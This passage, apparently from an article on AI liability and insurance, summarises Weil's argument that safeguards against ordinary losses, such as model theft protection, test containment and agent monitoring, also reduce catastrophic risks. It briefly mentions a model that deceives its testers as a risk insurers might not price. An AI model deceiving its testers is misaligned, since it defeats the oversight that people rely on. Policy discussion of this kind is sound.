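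Weil argues that the precautions that prevent ordinary losses, such as protecting models from theft, containing them during tests and monitoring what agents do, would also reduce the most serious dangers. He cites the July break-in at Hugging Face, which involved failures that could also occur in a far worse accident. The overlap is probably incomplete. A safeguard against a model that deceives its testers, for example, might not prevent any ordinary claims, in which case insurers would have no reason to ask for it. A government that wanted it would have to require it directly.
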